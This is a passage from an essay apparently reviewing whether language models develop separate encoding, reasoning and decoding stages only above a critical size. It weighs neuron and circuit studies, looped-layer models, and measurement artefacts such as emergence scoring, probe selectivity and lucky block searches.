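Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, extended the method to 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters, including five that also process images. Removing the selected units did not hurt performance significantly more than removing random ones. On a mathematics benchmark, removing the *least* active units hurt performance more than removing the selected ones. Removing the units selected with arithmetic also hurt social reasoning more than removing those selected with the social stories.

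Four of these models are also in Han and colleagues' study: Mistral-Small, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. So the same models can look divided with one method and undivided with another. If researchers used the first method on large models and the second on small ones, they could easily mistake the difference between methods for evidence of a critical size.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that a few neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. AlKhamissi and colleagues' method looks for large differences in activation, so it tends to select these neurons, and setting them to zero can ruin a model's performance on any task. This might explain why models without AlKhamissi and colleagues' language units couldn't understand any written task, whereas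 Han and colleagues' language neurons had almost no effect on reasoning. Attribution patching is less likely to select a neuron just because its activation is large, since the neuron must also affect the answer.

### Circuits for language and for other tasks

Hanna and colleagues studied one model with 2 billion parameters and four with 7 or 8 billion. They compared five tasks that depend on the form of language, such as choosing "is" or "are", with five that need knowledge or reasoning, such as naming a capital or tracking which object is in which box.

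For each task, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward networks that preserves at least 85% of the model's performance. All the other connections carry activations from a different prompt, so the circuit must do the task by itself.

The connections that circuits shared showed little sign of a division between language tasks and the other tasks. The median overlap was 15% between two language tasks, and 11% both between two of the other tasks and between a language task and one of the others. Every circuit included the feed-forward networks of all layers. This doesn't contradict Han and colleagues, because two tasks can use the same feed-forward network but different neurons inside it.

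A division did appear when the researchers used the circuit for one task to do another. They measured this as

(circuit's score − altered score) / (full model's score − altered score)

The altered score is what the model gets when it sees only the different prompt. A result of 0 means the circuit is no help, and 1 means it does as well as the full model. The medians were 0.11 between language tasks and 0.14 between the other tasks, but only 0.01 and 0.05 between the two groups. These numbers are all small, but sorting the tasks by them put all five language tasks in one group. The separation was clearer for circuits of individual neurons.

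Hanna and colleagues think this measure can detect more than overlap because it gives more weight to important connections, whereas overlap counts all connections equally. On this measure, language and other tasks are already partly separate in models with at most 8 billion parameters. But the results are averages over five models, so they don't show whether the 2-billion-parameter model is less divided than the rest. The method needed too much memory and computation for larger models, and smaller models generally fail some of the tasks.

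### States in written reasoning

Models could also specialise by entering different states at different times. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, studied models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. As each model wrote out solutions, the researchers recorded the hidden state at one of its layers at the end of every sentence. They then fitted a statistical model that switches between a few states, each with its own rule for how the hidden state changes from one sentence to the next.

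Another language model labelled each sentence by its role, such as planning, calculating or checking earlier work. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, one state contained 78% of the sentences about uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. In the 14-billion-parameter model, these two kinds of sentence fell mainly into different states.

Harrasse and colleagues describe the smaller model as the most sharply specialised of the three they compared, which goes against Ng's expectation that functions become more distinct as models grow. The smaller model separates self-monitoring as a whole from other roles more clearly than the larger model does. Yet Harrasse and colleagues also suggest that the larger model has more specialised machinery, because it separates two kinds of self-monitoring from each other. If both count as greater specialisation, the comparison can't show whether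 specialisation increases with size.

The number of states shows no clear trend with model size either. Harrasse and colleagues calculated an effective number of states, which is 4 if a model uses four states equally and lower if it uses some more than others. After training for reasoning, the average was 5.3 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 4.7 for 8 billion, 5.8 for 14 billion and 5.6 for 32 billion, and individual results varied by about one state. The smallest model averaged 2.6 before this training, so its effective number of states doubled without any change in size.

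These states describe written chains of thought, not computation within one forward pass, and they are neither layers nor groups of neurons. The smallest model was a version specialised for mathematics, and the labelled sentences came from school mathematics problems, which may have made its states easier to identify.

### Would less interference require a larger model?

The brain may have separate networks because they save energy, since only a few neurons need to be active at a time. Language models are not trained to save energy, so Han and colleagues propose that separation reduces interference.

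Interference could occur while a model processes text. For example, predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel may require logic to rule out suspects, social reasoning to understand motives, and physical reasoning to work out a bullet's path. If the same neurons represented all of these at once, the information could get mixed up. Interference could also occur during training. If a neuron is used for both arithmetic and social reasoning, adjusting it to improve the arithmetic may make the social reasoning worse.

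Han and colleagues don't derive a prediction about model size from this explanation, which could favor separation in either larger or smaller models. A larger model has more neurons, so it can more easily give each function its own, but functions interfere more in a smaller model, which would therefore gain more from keeping them apart. If the extra neurons are what matters, separation should increase gradually as models gain them, since nothing in the explanation implies a sudden change at a particular size.

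Han and colleagues also cite earlier work on much simpler networks. In one study, small recurrent networks trained on several tasks developed groups of neurons that were each active in only one task. In another, an image network trained to recognise both faces and objects developed a separate part for each. Networks can therefore separate functions without billions of parameters, at least when they can learn the tasks.

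## Can small networks be trained to have separate stages?

If the critical size were a hard limit, no method of training could give a smaller network separate stages. Some researchers have investigated this by giving small networks tasks that require several steps and looking at how the layers divide the work. Others have built the stages into the network's design.

### Learning a tree of hidden symbols

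The Random Hierarchy Model is a method for generating artificial text, not a neural network. It starts with one symbol, the root, and replaces it with a group of symbols according to a rule. Each further round replaces every symbol in the same way. With *s* symbols per group and *L* rounds, the final sequence has *s*ᴸ symbols, so three rounds with groups of two produce 2³ = 8 symbols. The network receives only the final sequence.

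Suppose the rules are A → BC, B → DE, C → FG and H → FK, and B is always followed by C. After D, E and F, the next symbol must be G. F alone could be followed by G or K, but DE must come from B, C follows B, and C produces FG. B and C are hidden steps, like the spider in the question about webs.

*How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) used a similar grammar that produces 16 symbols in four rounds. The transformers had four layers and about 2.4 million parameters, a fiftieth as many as the smallest GPT-2. For this grammar, an exact algorithm can compute the probability of each hidden symbol, and the trained networks' predictions closely matched those probabilities. Attention patterns and probes showed that successive layers reconstructed successive levels of the tree. This is a clear case of ordered steps in a tiny network, although the researchers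 gave it exactly as many layers as the tree had levels.

In *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, Liu (2025) trained six-layer networks with about 19 million parameters on the Random Hierarchy Model. A causal version predicted each symbol from the earlier ones, as most language models do. A masked version filled in missing symbols from those on both sides, as BERT does.

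Liu's specialisation score measures how much a layer's attention varies with the tokens' places in the tree. A layer that attends equally to a symbol's sibling and to a symbol from a distant branch gets a low score, and a layer that treats them differently gets a high one. The average over all layers went through three phases in training:

- In the first 5,000 steps, the score rose from about 0.1 to between 0.5 and 0.6, while the networks memorised training sequences.
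- Up to about 15,000 steps, it stayed level, while they learned to handle new sequences of the same kind.
- Up to 35,000 steps, they learned to handle new combinations of known rules, and sequences in which the common and rare rules were at different levels of the tree. The score slipped from about 0.6 to 0.5 in the causal network and barely changed in the masked one.

Most of the specialisation therefore appeared before the networks could generalise to new combinations. Liu suggests that the later dip in the causal network reflects work becoming concentrated in layer 0.

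The causal network specialised in its first two layers, with layer 1 scoring highest on new combinations (0.49) and layer 0 on the shifted sequences (0.51). The masked network specialised in its last layer, layer 5, which scored just over 0.5 on both. Liu's explanation is that a causal network has to extract the structure as it reads from left to right, whereas a masked one can first gather information from both sides. But the masked network also learned to name the root, which depends on the whole tree, and this extra task could have moved the specialised processing to the last layer.

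The middle layers do not stand out in either version, although Ng's proposal suggests they would. Layers 2 and 3 scored only about 0.08 or less. Liu also describes the two scores of 0.51 as comparable performance, but they measure attention, not accuracy. Liu acknowledges that only an intervention could show whether specialised layers cause the generalisation. The study does show that layers can take on different roles in a network far smaller than any Ng considered.

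The amount of training data, as well as the network's size, affects how much of the tree a network represents. In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (2024), hidden representations captured deeper levels as the training set grew. A small network without a clear hierarchy may have had too little data.

### Networks built in three parts

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built the stages into a language model with 3.5 billion parameters, later known as Huginn. Two layers, the prelude, turn the text into an internal representation *e*. A core of four layers runs *r* times, and two final layers, the coda, produce the prediction:

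*s*(*i*) = core(*e*, *s*(*i* − 1)), for *i* = 1 to *r*

prediction = coda(*s*(*r*))

The starting state *s*(0) is random. The core receives *e* again on every pass, so the question stays available to it throughout. With 32 passes, the model is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers deep, although it stores weights for only eight layers.

Geiping and colleagues chose this design because the middle layers of ordinary models are largely interchangeable, unlike the first and last. They trained the model on 800 billion tokens and randomly varied the number of passes through the core, so the core had to learn an operation that works when repeated. More passes improved the model's answers, but the gains levelled off sooner on simple science questions than on school mathematics, as one would expect if the core does some of the reasoning.

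However, a block called the prelude doesn't necessarily do all the encoding. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined Huginn and three other models with repeated layers. They measured how widely each layer spreads its attention, and how well a probe and the logit lens can each answer questions from the layer's hidden states.

Blayney and colleagues found that Huginn's attention didn't follow the sequence seen in any ordinary model they compared it with. They attribute this to its design, which rescales the hidden state at every layer. Ouro, a 1.4-billion-parameter model that repeats its entire stack and has no prelude or coda, showed the clearest sequence. Each pass went through roughly the same stages as a whole ordinary model. At the start of later passes, the early layers converted the hidden state back out of the form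 close to words that the previous pass had ended in. Parcae, with 770 million parameters, also resembled a version of itself trained without repetition.

A model can develop ordered stages without anyone assigning them to particular layers, and assigning them doesn't guarantee that the usual stages will develop. The three measures don't isolate reasoning, though, because a layer that spreads its attention widely could be doing something else.

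### Encode, Think, Decode

In *Encode, Think, Decode*, Koishekenov, Lipani and Cancedda (2025) started from OLMo-2 1B, an ordinary model with 16 layers. To divide it, they measured the angle by which each layer turns the hidden state. The angles fell quickly over the first layers and then levelled off, and they used an algorithm to locate the bend in the curve, which set the first boundary. They repeated the procedure from the last layer backwards to find the second, which gave seven layers for encoding, four for thinking and five for decoding.

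They then reran the last phase of the model's pretraining (50 billion tokens, about 1.25% as many as the first phase), with the model running its four thinking layers up to five times. The first row of the table shows the same model after the same phase without repeating those layers. The mathematics column averages GSM8K (school problems) and MATH (competition problems), and all scores are percentages.

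| Passes | Layers run | Factual recall | Reading comprehension | Mathematics | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 37.55 | 52.19 | 24.31 | 44.05 | 4.57 |
| 2 | 20 | 38.10 | 56.14 | 28.27 | 51.10 | 5.45 |
| 3 | 24 | 37.55 | 56.07 | 30.29 | 54.36 | 6.22 |
| 4 | 28 | 37.74 | 57.76 | 29.62 | 55.50 | 3.73 |
| 5 | 32 | 38.23 | 58.50 | 30.45 | 56.56 | 4.33 |

The 12.5-point gain on GSM8K is large for a model of this size. The largest gain on MATH is only 1.65 points, which Koishekenov and colleagues report as a 36% improvement, and it disappears with a fourth pass.

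Factual recall, a control task that Ng's experiments lacked, hardly improved, so the extra passes don't help with everything. But reading comprehension improved about as much as mathematics, so the word "thinking" may overstate what the four layers do. One of the reading tests also requires some calculation, so the two categories overlap.

Koishekenov and colleagues also trained versions of the model with the repeated block at different positions. Counting from 1, layers 8 to 11 were best for mathematics and layers 4 to 7 for reading comprehension, while recall was about the same wherever the block was placed. A model with 1 billion parameters therefore showed the order Ng proposed, with reading before reasoning. The result shows where training can make an extra pass useful, which may differ from where the original model did the work. Still, the position clearly matters. Running the whole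 stack twice takes as much compute as running the four thinking layers five times, but it raised the mathematics score only to 24.99.

### Repeating the middle or everything

But a loop need not leave out the ends of the stack when a model learns it from the beginning of training. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) compared seven designs in models with 70, 100, 200, 300 and 500 million parameters. Some designs repeated the whole stack and others only the middle, either as a sequence or one layer at a time. The rest repeated only parts of each layer. The main measure was how well the models predicted web text.

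Repeating the middle layers as a sequence worked best when little computing power was available for training. With more computing power, repeating the full stack reached a lower loss, and its advantage was clearer in larger models with more training data. If larger models had more distinct stages, repeating only the middle might be expected to work better as models grow, since repeating the full stack means encoding and decoding again on every pass. However, a model with 500 million parameters is still small, and Ekbote and colleagues made only a few comparisons at 1 billion.

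Repeating the middle layers may also give more improvement per unit of computation simply because the loop is shorter, even if those layers do nothing special. The 500-million-parameter model has 12 layers and repeats the middle four. Two passes through those four make 16 layers in all, compared with 24 for two passes through the full stack. None of the seven designs repeated only the first or last third, which would have tested whether the location matters. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such models, describes one that repeats an early block and, given a large enough training budget, predicts text better than ordinary models for the same computation.

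In the 70- and 100-million-parameter models, which ran up to 32 passes, adding passes helped less and less and eventually made the models worse, and some training runs became unstable. Small adapters that let the weights differ slightly from pass to pass helped most when there were many passes. This suggests that part of the problem is that the same layers have to do different work on each pass.

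How well a model predicts ordinary text is also an imperfect guide to how well it reasons. Le and colleagues discuss a comparison between a model that runs a 12-layer block twice and one with 24 separate layers, both trained on 250 billion tokens. The model with the repeated block solved more mathematics problems (34.3% against 29.3%) but was worse at predicting text (perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40, where lower is better).

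A model with fixed outer layers doesn't need a fixed order for its middle layers. In *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model kept four layers fixed at each end and chose the order of the layers between them as it ran. Its training loss was competitive with that of ordinary models with as many parameters.

### Two baselines for a loop

Sukthanker and Cameron found no significant gain from an untrained loop in Qwen3-8B. They also trained loops into Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters. They argue that a loop has to beat two baselines.

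The first is a control model that gets the same further training but has no loop. Without it, any effect of the training would be attributed to the loop. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 88.7% on school mathematics in its original form and 92.0% with a loop added but no further training. After both versions received the same light training, their scores differed by less than one point.

The other baseline is the best use of the same computation without a loop. If a model has *N* layers and *m* of them run again, each token takes (*N* + *m*)/*N* times as much computation. The smallest model has 24 layers and repeats six, so each token takes 30/24 = 1.25 times as much. The unlooped twin could use that extra computation to write a longer answer.

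Small models also tend to keep reasoning until they run out of tokens, so a loop may help only by making them finish. Sukthanker and Cameron therefore tried a rule that cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer. The rule raised the unlooped 0.8-billion-parameter model's score from 44% to 54%, more than the loop did. In the table's comparison at equal computation, the looped and unlooped versions both used the rule. Scores are averages over two mathematics tests.

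| Parameters | Twin | Looped | Best unlooped, equal computation | Looped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 44.2% | 48.3% | 54.8% | 57.3% |
| 4 billion | 82.7% | 82.3% | 88.2% | 87.7% |
| 9 billion | 86.5% | 85.9% | 90.2% | 90.2% |

Only the smallest model beat both baselines. A loop changed the 4-billion-parameter model's scores by less than one point even on harder tests, where the 9-billion-parameter model scored 6 to 13 points higher. So easy tests alone don't explain the lack of a gain.

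An automatic search selected the layers to loop, and for the harder tests it chose mostly the first eight or so. The results therefore provide little evidence about a reasoning stage in the middle, although they seem to reverse Ng's pattern. Another method looped middle layers of the 4-billion-parameter model. Adding the loop before the model's training in reasoning made no significant difference, and adding it afterwards lowered the average score from 60.3% to 51.0%. The amount of training may also matter, since none of these larger models received more than about 0.5 billion tokens of training with a loop before the tests, a hundredth of what Koishekenov and colleagues used. Sukthanker and Cameron don't know why only the small model gained.

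Encode, Think, Decode controls for the effect of training, because its baseline had the same training without repetition. Koishekenov and colleagues compared the looped model with other loops at equal computation, but not with longer answers from the unlooped model. The gain on GSM8K is real, but using the doubled computation for longer answers might have produced a larger one.

### What small networks can do and what they usually learn

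Sukthanker and Cameron also trained a model with only 113 million parameters from scratch. The ordinary version reached a loss of 3.308, and adding the best loop they could find after training lowered it only to 3.306. A version that ran layers 4 to 7 twice throughout training reached 3.289. An ordinary model given the same training compute did better still, at 3.250, so the loop wasn't worth the extra compute. But the result shows that four layers in a very small model can learn to use a second pass, even though no block in the normally trained model benefits much from one.

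Ng looked for useful blocks in models that had already been trained. Failing to find one in a small model is evidence that ordinary pretraining didn't produce one, but not that a network of that size can't have one. The same applies to GPT-2, whose neurons barely distinguish between kinds of reasoning. A hard limit on ordered steps is very hard to reconcile with a 2.4-million-parameter network that moves up a tree one level at a time. The evidence still allows a weaker version of Ng's claim, that training on ordinary text tends to separate the stages only in large models.

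A plausible reason for this tendency is that the tree networks had a single, artificial task, while a language model has to use the same few layers for grammar, facts, arithmetic and everything else. When Curth and colleagues fine-tuned small models on family puzzles, the models that learned to finish easy puzzles in earlier layers also lost their general language ability. A small network may be able to keep stages separate only when it has little else to do. If so, any critical parameter count would depend on how varied the training data is. Researchers could test this by mixing tree sequences with increasing amounts of ordinary text and checking, at several model sizes, whether the levels of the tree stay in separate layers.

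## Could the threshold be an artefact of measurement?

Large models could look more clearly divided into encoding, reasoning and decoding than small ones even if the division didn't depend on size. The division could also seem to appear suddenly as models get larger when it actually develops gradually. Both errors can come from ordinary choices about how to score answers, which layers to search and which models to compare.

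### Sudden abilities and smooth scores

Researchers had already debated whether language models gain some abilities only above a critical size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They listed more than 20 such abilities with the size at which each first appeared. For example, GPT-3 models began to add three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion.

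The scoring method can produce such jumps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Whole answers correct | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 3 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
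| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

The middle column looks like an ability that suddenly appears, although the model is only making fewer and fewer small mistakes.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of score explains most reported cases of emergence. They gave arithmetic problems to GPT-3 models of four sizes. As size increased, accuracy jumped, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. Some small models that had seemed unable to do the problems occasionally succeeded when tested on a larger set. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

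Wei and colleagues had noticed part of this. On six tasks, small models that scored close to random were already giving the right answers more probability. But they pointed out that abilities also emerge on classification tasks, which don't have long answers that a model could get partly right.

Later studies found jumps that remain with smoother scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), performance on two broad exams began to improve once a model's pretraining loss fell below a certain value. This happened whether performance was scored by accuracy, the probability of the right answer, or the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly together.

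The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also disputes how Schaeffer and colleagues identified jumps across BIG-Bench. Their formula divides the total improvement by the median step between one model and the next. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the steps are 5, 10 and 70. The median step is 10, so the result is 85/10 = 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent even though the last model is far ahead of the others.

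By November 2026, Barez and colleagues had concluded that scoring explains some of the reported jumps but not all. They consider it an open question which of the remaining jumps reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

Ng's mathematics test gives partial credit, so it largely avoids the problem. Han and colleagues' study of neurons is more vulnerable, because it left out any task on which a model got both prompts right in fewer than 60% of the pairs. If the two answers are independent, a model with 75% accuracy per prompt gets 56% of pairs right and is left out, while one with 80% gets 64% and is included. A small improvement in accuracy can therefore determine whether the study looks for specialised neurons in a model.

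Even if a model's ability really does jump, its structure may have changed gradually. Barez and colleagues describe small networks that memorise the training examples before they learn modular arithmetic. Accuracy on new examples stays low for a long time and then rises sharply, but the circuit that solves them has been growing gradually. A large model could likewise start solving problems suddenly after its stages had slowly become separate.

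### Models that fail the task

Researchers can't find the circuit for a task in a model that can't do the task. Whatever their methods pick out in such a model, as in the comparison with GPT-2, may have nothing to do with the task. These results are therefore weak evidence that small models don't separate reasoning from encoding and decoding.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to separate ability from size. The study examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each starting from different random weights. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. At smaller sizes, some runs learned the task and others never did, although runs of the same size had the same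 design.

Suppose a measure of separation is 0.5 in every run that learns a task and 0.2 in every run that doesn't, whatever the model's size. If 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% of runs succeed at four increasing sizes, the average separation is 0.23, 0.29, 0.41 and 0.47. Separation appears to depend on size, but comparing only the successful runs would give 0.5 at every size.

The obvious remedy is to compare models that are equally good at the task. However, a defender of Ng's proposal could object that this comparison removes the effect being tested. If small models fail because their functions are entangled, the few small models that succeed will be those whose functions are separate.

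An intervention could settle which comes first. Baherwani and colleagues took the first checkpoint at which a model could do a task and imposed the attention patterns of its 16 most influential heads on the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the new patterns helped cause the ability. Nobody has done an equivalent experiment for encoding, reasoning and decoding.

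### Five layers of 64 or one of 12

On the dnhkng blog, Ng places the encoding stage in roughly the first five of Qwen3.5-27B's 64 layers, or 8% of its depth. The same share of the smallest GPT-2's 12 layers is about one layer, so it would be hard to tell a separate encoding stage from an unusual first layer.

The boundaries between functions would also be blurrier in a smaller model. Suppose encoding takes up the first 12.5% of a model's computation and decoding the last 12.5%. Each would fill eight layers of a 64-layer model, but only one and a half layers of a 12-layer model. The smaller model's second layer would then do both encoding and reasoning, and its eleventh both reasoning and decoding. Repeating or removing either layer would affect two functions, even though both models perform the functions in the same order.

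A layer with two jobs really is entangled, and the measurement correctly shows this. But the cause would be the model's small number of layers, not its small number of parameters, so a wide 12-layer model would have the same problem.

This effect is also gradual. Two boundaries can produce at most two mixed layers, which make up 17% of a 12-layer model, 7% of a 28-layer model and 3% of a 64-layer model. The effect could therefore distort a comparison between GPT-2 and a large model, but it is too small to explain much of a difference between two Qwen models. Researchers can reduce it by merging each model's layers into the same number of groups before comparing the models.

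### The luckiest of 3,240 blocks

Ng chose the best of 3,240 blocks using 16 questions per test. To estimate how much luck could contribute, suppose that no block has any real effect and that repeating layers moves the score on each question up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average change then has a standard deviation of 0.2/√16 = 0.05 over 16 questions and 0.018 over 120. The table shows the gain the best block would have on average, assuming the average changes follow a normal distribution.

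| Independent blocks | Best block, in standard deviations | Gain on 16 questions | Gain on 120 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 3,240 | 3.55 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The figure of 0.2 is a guess, and the gains would change in proportion to it. For comparison, the best block in Qwen3.5-27B raised the mathematics score by 0.12 on the 16 questions.

The blocks aren't independent, however. Repeating layers 45 to 51 is almost the same as repeating layers 45 to 52, so their scores will be similar. This overlap reduces the gain expected from luck, but by less than a third if the 3,240 blocks are equivalent to only 100 independent ones. It also makes luck harder to recognise, because when one block scores high by chance, its neighbours tend to as well, and the heatmap shows a patch that looks like a circuit.

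The scores aren't pure noise, though, because the choice of layers affects them systematically. For the dnhkng post on Qwen3.5-27B, Ng trained a statistical model on 4,411 arrangements of layers and used it to predict the scores of 232 others. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.94 for EQ and 0.79 for mathematics. But all the scores came from the same 32 questions, so the gains may not carry over to new ones.

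When Ng retested the best candidates on larger sets of questions, the highest combined gain was 46% smaller than in the original searches. Luck probably explains some of the drop, but the questions also changed. The original 16 leaned towards cube roots, while half of the 120 new ones were square roots.

The leaderboard result is Ng's best evidence that the gain at 72 billion parameters is real rather than luck. A claim about model size would require running the same kind of search on small models and then testing the results on new questions.

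The searches would also have to be equally thorough. A 28-layer model has only 406 possible blocks, so by the same calculation its best block would gain 0.15 by chance instead of 0.18. Panuganti, whose CircuitProbe study found that repetition harmed 7-billion-parameter models, tried only ten blocks in one of them, where chance would add about 0.08. Searches that cover larger models or test more blocks will tend to find larger gains even when the models work in the same way.

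### A threshold at 14 billion parameters

A threshold can also come from the researcher's choice of cut-off. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple version, in which a score *z* rises smoothly with the size *s* of a model:

*z* = *a* log *s* + *b*

If a researcher counts a model as having the ability only when *z* is above a cut-off, the ability appears all at once, at a "critical size" that depends on the cut-off.

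Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) report a threshold of this kind in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They put different instructions before the same question. One version might be "Your answer will be scored for correctness", and the other "A friend is asking you this casually". They trained probes to identify from a model's hidden states which version it had received. They used six such contrasts, covering things like risk, effort and the audience's expertise. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

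| Model | Lowest of six | Average | Probes at 0.80 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0 of 6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.99 | 1.00 | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6 of 6 |
| Llama-4-Scout (109 billion) | 0.43 | 0.74 | 2 of 6 |

Li and colleagues call 14 billion parameters a qualitative threshold because all six probes reach 0.80 at that size, and they describe a phase transition at around 10 billion. But the only model they tested below 10 billion has 0.6 billion parameters, and average accuracy rises from 0.63 to 0.85 to 1.00 with no obvious break.

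The threshold is also very sensitive to single mistakes and to the choice of cut-off. Each contrast had 400 examples, 80 of them for testing, so an accuracy of 0.80 means 64 correct answers. With one more mistake, the weakest probe in the 14-billion-parameter model would have scored 0.79, and the threshold would have moved to 30 billion. With a cut-off of 0.65, four of the six probes would pass even in the smallest model.

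The threshold depends as much on how model size is measured as on the cut-off. The 30-billion model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token. When the four Qwen models are ordered by active parameters, the threshold at 14 billion disappears. The models with 0.6, 3, 14 and 22 billion active parameters have average accuracies of 0.63, 1.00, 0.85 and 1.00, respectively.

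The Llama model scores lower than two Qwen models with fewer parameters, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that training and design matter as well as size. All six of its scores are multiples of one seventh (3/7 is 0.43, 5/7 is 0.71 and 6/7 is 0.86). That would be an unlikely coincidence with 80 test examples, so the scores may come from a much smaller test.

One finding in the study resembles Ng's description of small models. In Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy stayed between 0.45 and 0.71 at every layer with no clear peak, whereas in the 14-billion-parameter model most probes peaked at layers 4 to 6. Li and colleagues call the information in the small model diffuse. But a probe that barely beats guessing will have flat accuracy across layers wherever the information is. With 80 test examples, the accuracy of guessing has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, which would hide a small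 peak.

### What a probe can learn by itself

Probe accuracy can rise with model size for reasons that have little to do with how the model works. Larger models usually have longer hidden states, which give the probe more numbers to work with. They also usually have more layers, so reporting only the best layer's accuracy gives them more chances to score well by luck.

A control task, in which a second probe learns random labels, helps with the first problem. Barez and colleagues give the standard comparison:

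selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a probe's accuracy on the real task rises from 0.80 in a small model to 0.95 in a large one, while its accuracy on the control task rises from 0.55 to 0.70. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is 0.25 in both models. The probe got better at learning labels of any kind, but the large model doesn't represent the property more distinctly. Any comparison of probes across model sizes, such as Bogdan's between Llama models with 3 and 70 billion parameters, needs to compare selectivity as well as accuracy.

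A probe may also succeed by detecting something simpler than the property it is named after. One of Li and colleagues' probes distinguishes "Answer immediately. Give only the final answer" from "Take your time. Show all your reasoning." In the 30-billion-parameter model, this probe was already perfect after the first layer, where it may be detecting words such as "immediately" rather than a decision about how much reasoning to do.

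One of Li and colleagues' two replies to this kind of objection is that their probes still averaged 81% accuracy on factual questions unlike those used for training. This rules out dependence on the original questions, but a probe that detects the wording of the instructions would also work on the new questions if the instructions stayed the same.

The other reply is stronger because it involves an intervention, in which the researchers added the direction found by a probe to the model's hidden states. In the 14-billion-parameter model, pushing towards "mathematical expert" and away from "small model that often makes mistakes" raised accuracy on school mathematics from 25% to 44%, so some of the directions do affect the answers. But pushing along the direction for the audience's expertise had almost no effect, although probes could detect that expertise almost perfectly in the larger models.

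The opposite intervention is to delete what a probe has found. If *w* is the probe's direction and *h* the hidden state, the edited state is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w* / |*w*|²) *w*

For *h* = (3, 4) and *w* = (1, 0), removing the part of *h* that the probe reads gives (0, 4), with the rest unchanged. If the model then does worse, it was probably using that information, but if it does just as well, there may be another copy elsewhere in the model.

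### Depth, width and data

Small and large models differ in more than parameter count, which can be misleading on its own. Wei and colleagues give an example. DeepMind's Gopher models needed 280 billion parameters to do well on the MMLU exam, but Chinchilla, a later DeepMind model, did well with 70 billion, so a critical size estimated from Gopher would have been four times too large. The two models used about the same amount of computation in training, but Chinchilla had fewer parameters and was trained on more text.

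*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* suggests comparing models by pretraining loss instead of size. By that measure, a small model trained for a long time can match a larger one trained briefly. If Ng is right about parameters, the larger model should still have more distinct stages at the same loss.

The Qwen3 family allows a partial check on the effect of depth. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters both have 28 layers, and those with 4 and 8 billion both have 36. If a measure of separation gave, say, 0.30 and 0.32 for the first pair and 0.45 and 0.47 for the second, nearly tripling the parameters at the same depth would have changed the score little. The extra layers would then be the likelier cause of the difference between the pairs.

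Chen and colleagues' count of useful four-layer blocks looks like this so far, but the comparison is incomplete without the 8-billion-parameter model. If its share of useful blocks were close to the 4-billion-parameter model's 81%, that would point to depth, while a much higher share would point to width or the number of parameters.

Experiments with tiny models show that a real threshold can exist in depth. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. With the width fixed, the shallowest models to succeed had three layers. Models with a single layer never succeeded, however wide they were. This is good evidence that not every threshold comes from the scoring. But this threshold is in the number of layers, which a parameter count reflects only indirectly.

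### One run of each size

Zhao and colleagues trained 200 models of each size on the addition task, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that added the longer numbers well and one that failed. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

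The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous score, the model's largest error on any token of the answer. This complicates both sides of the emergence debate, because an individual model either learns the skill or does not, but the size at which models learn it is partly a matter of chance.

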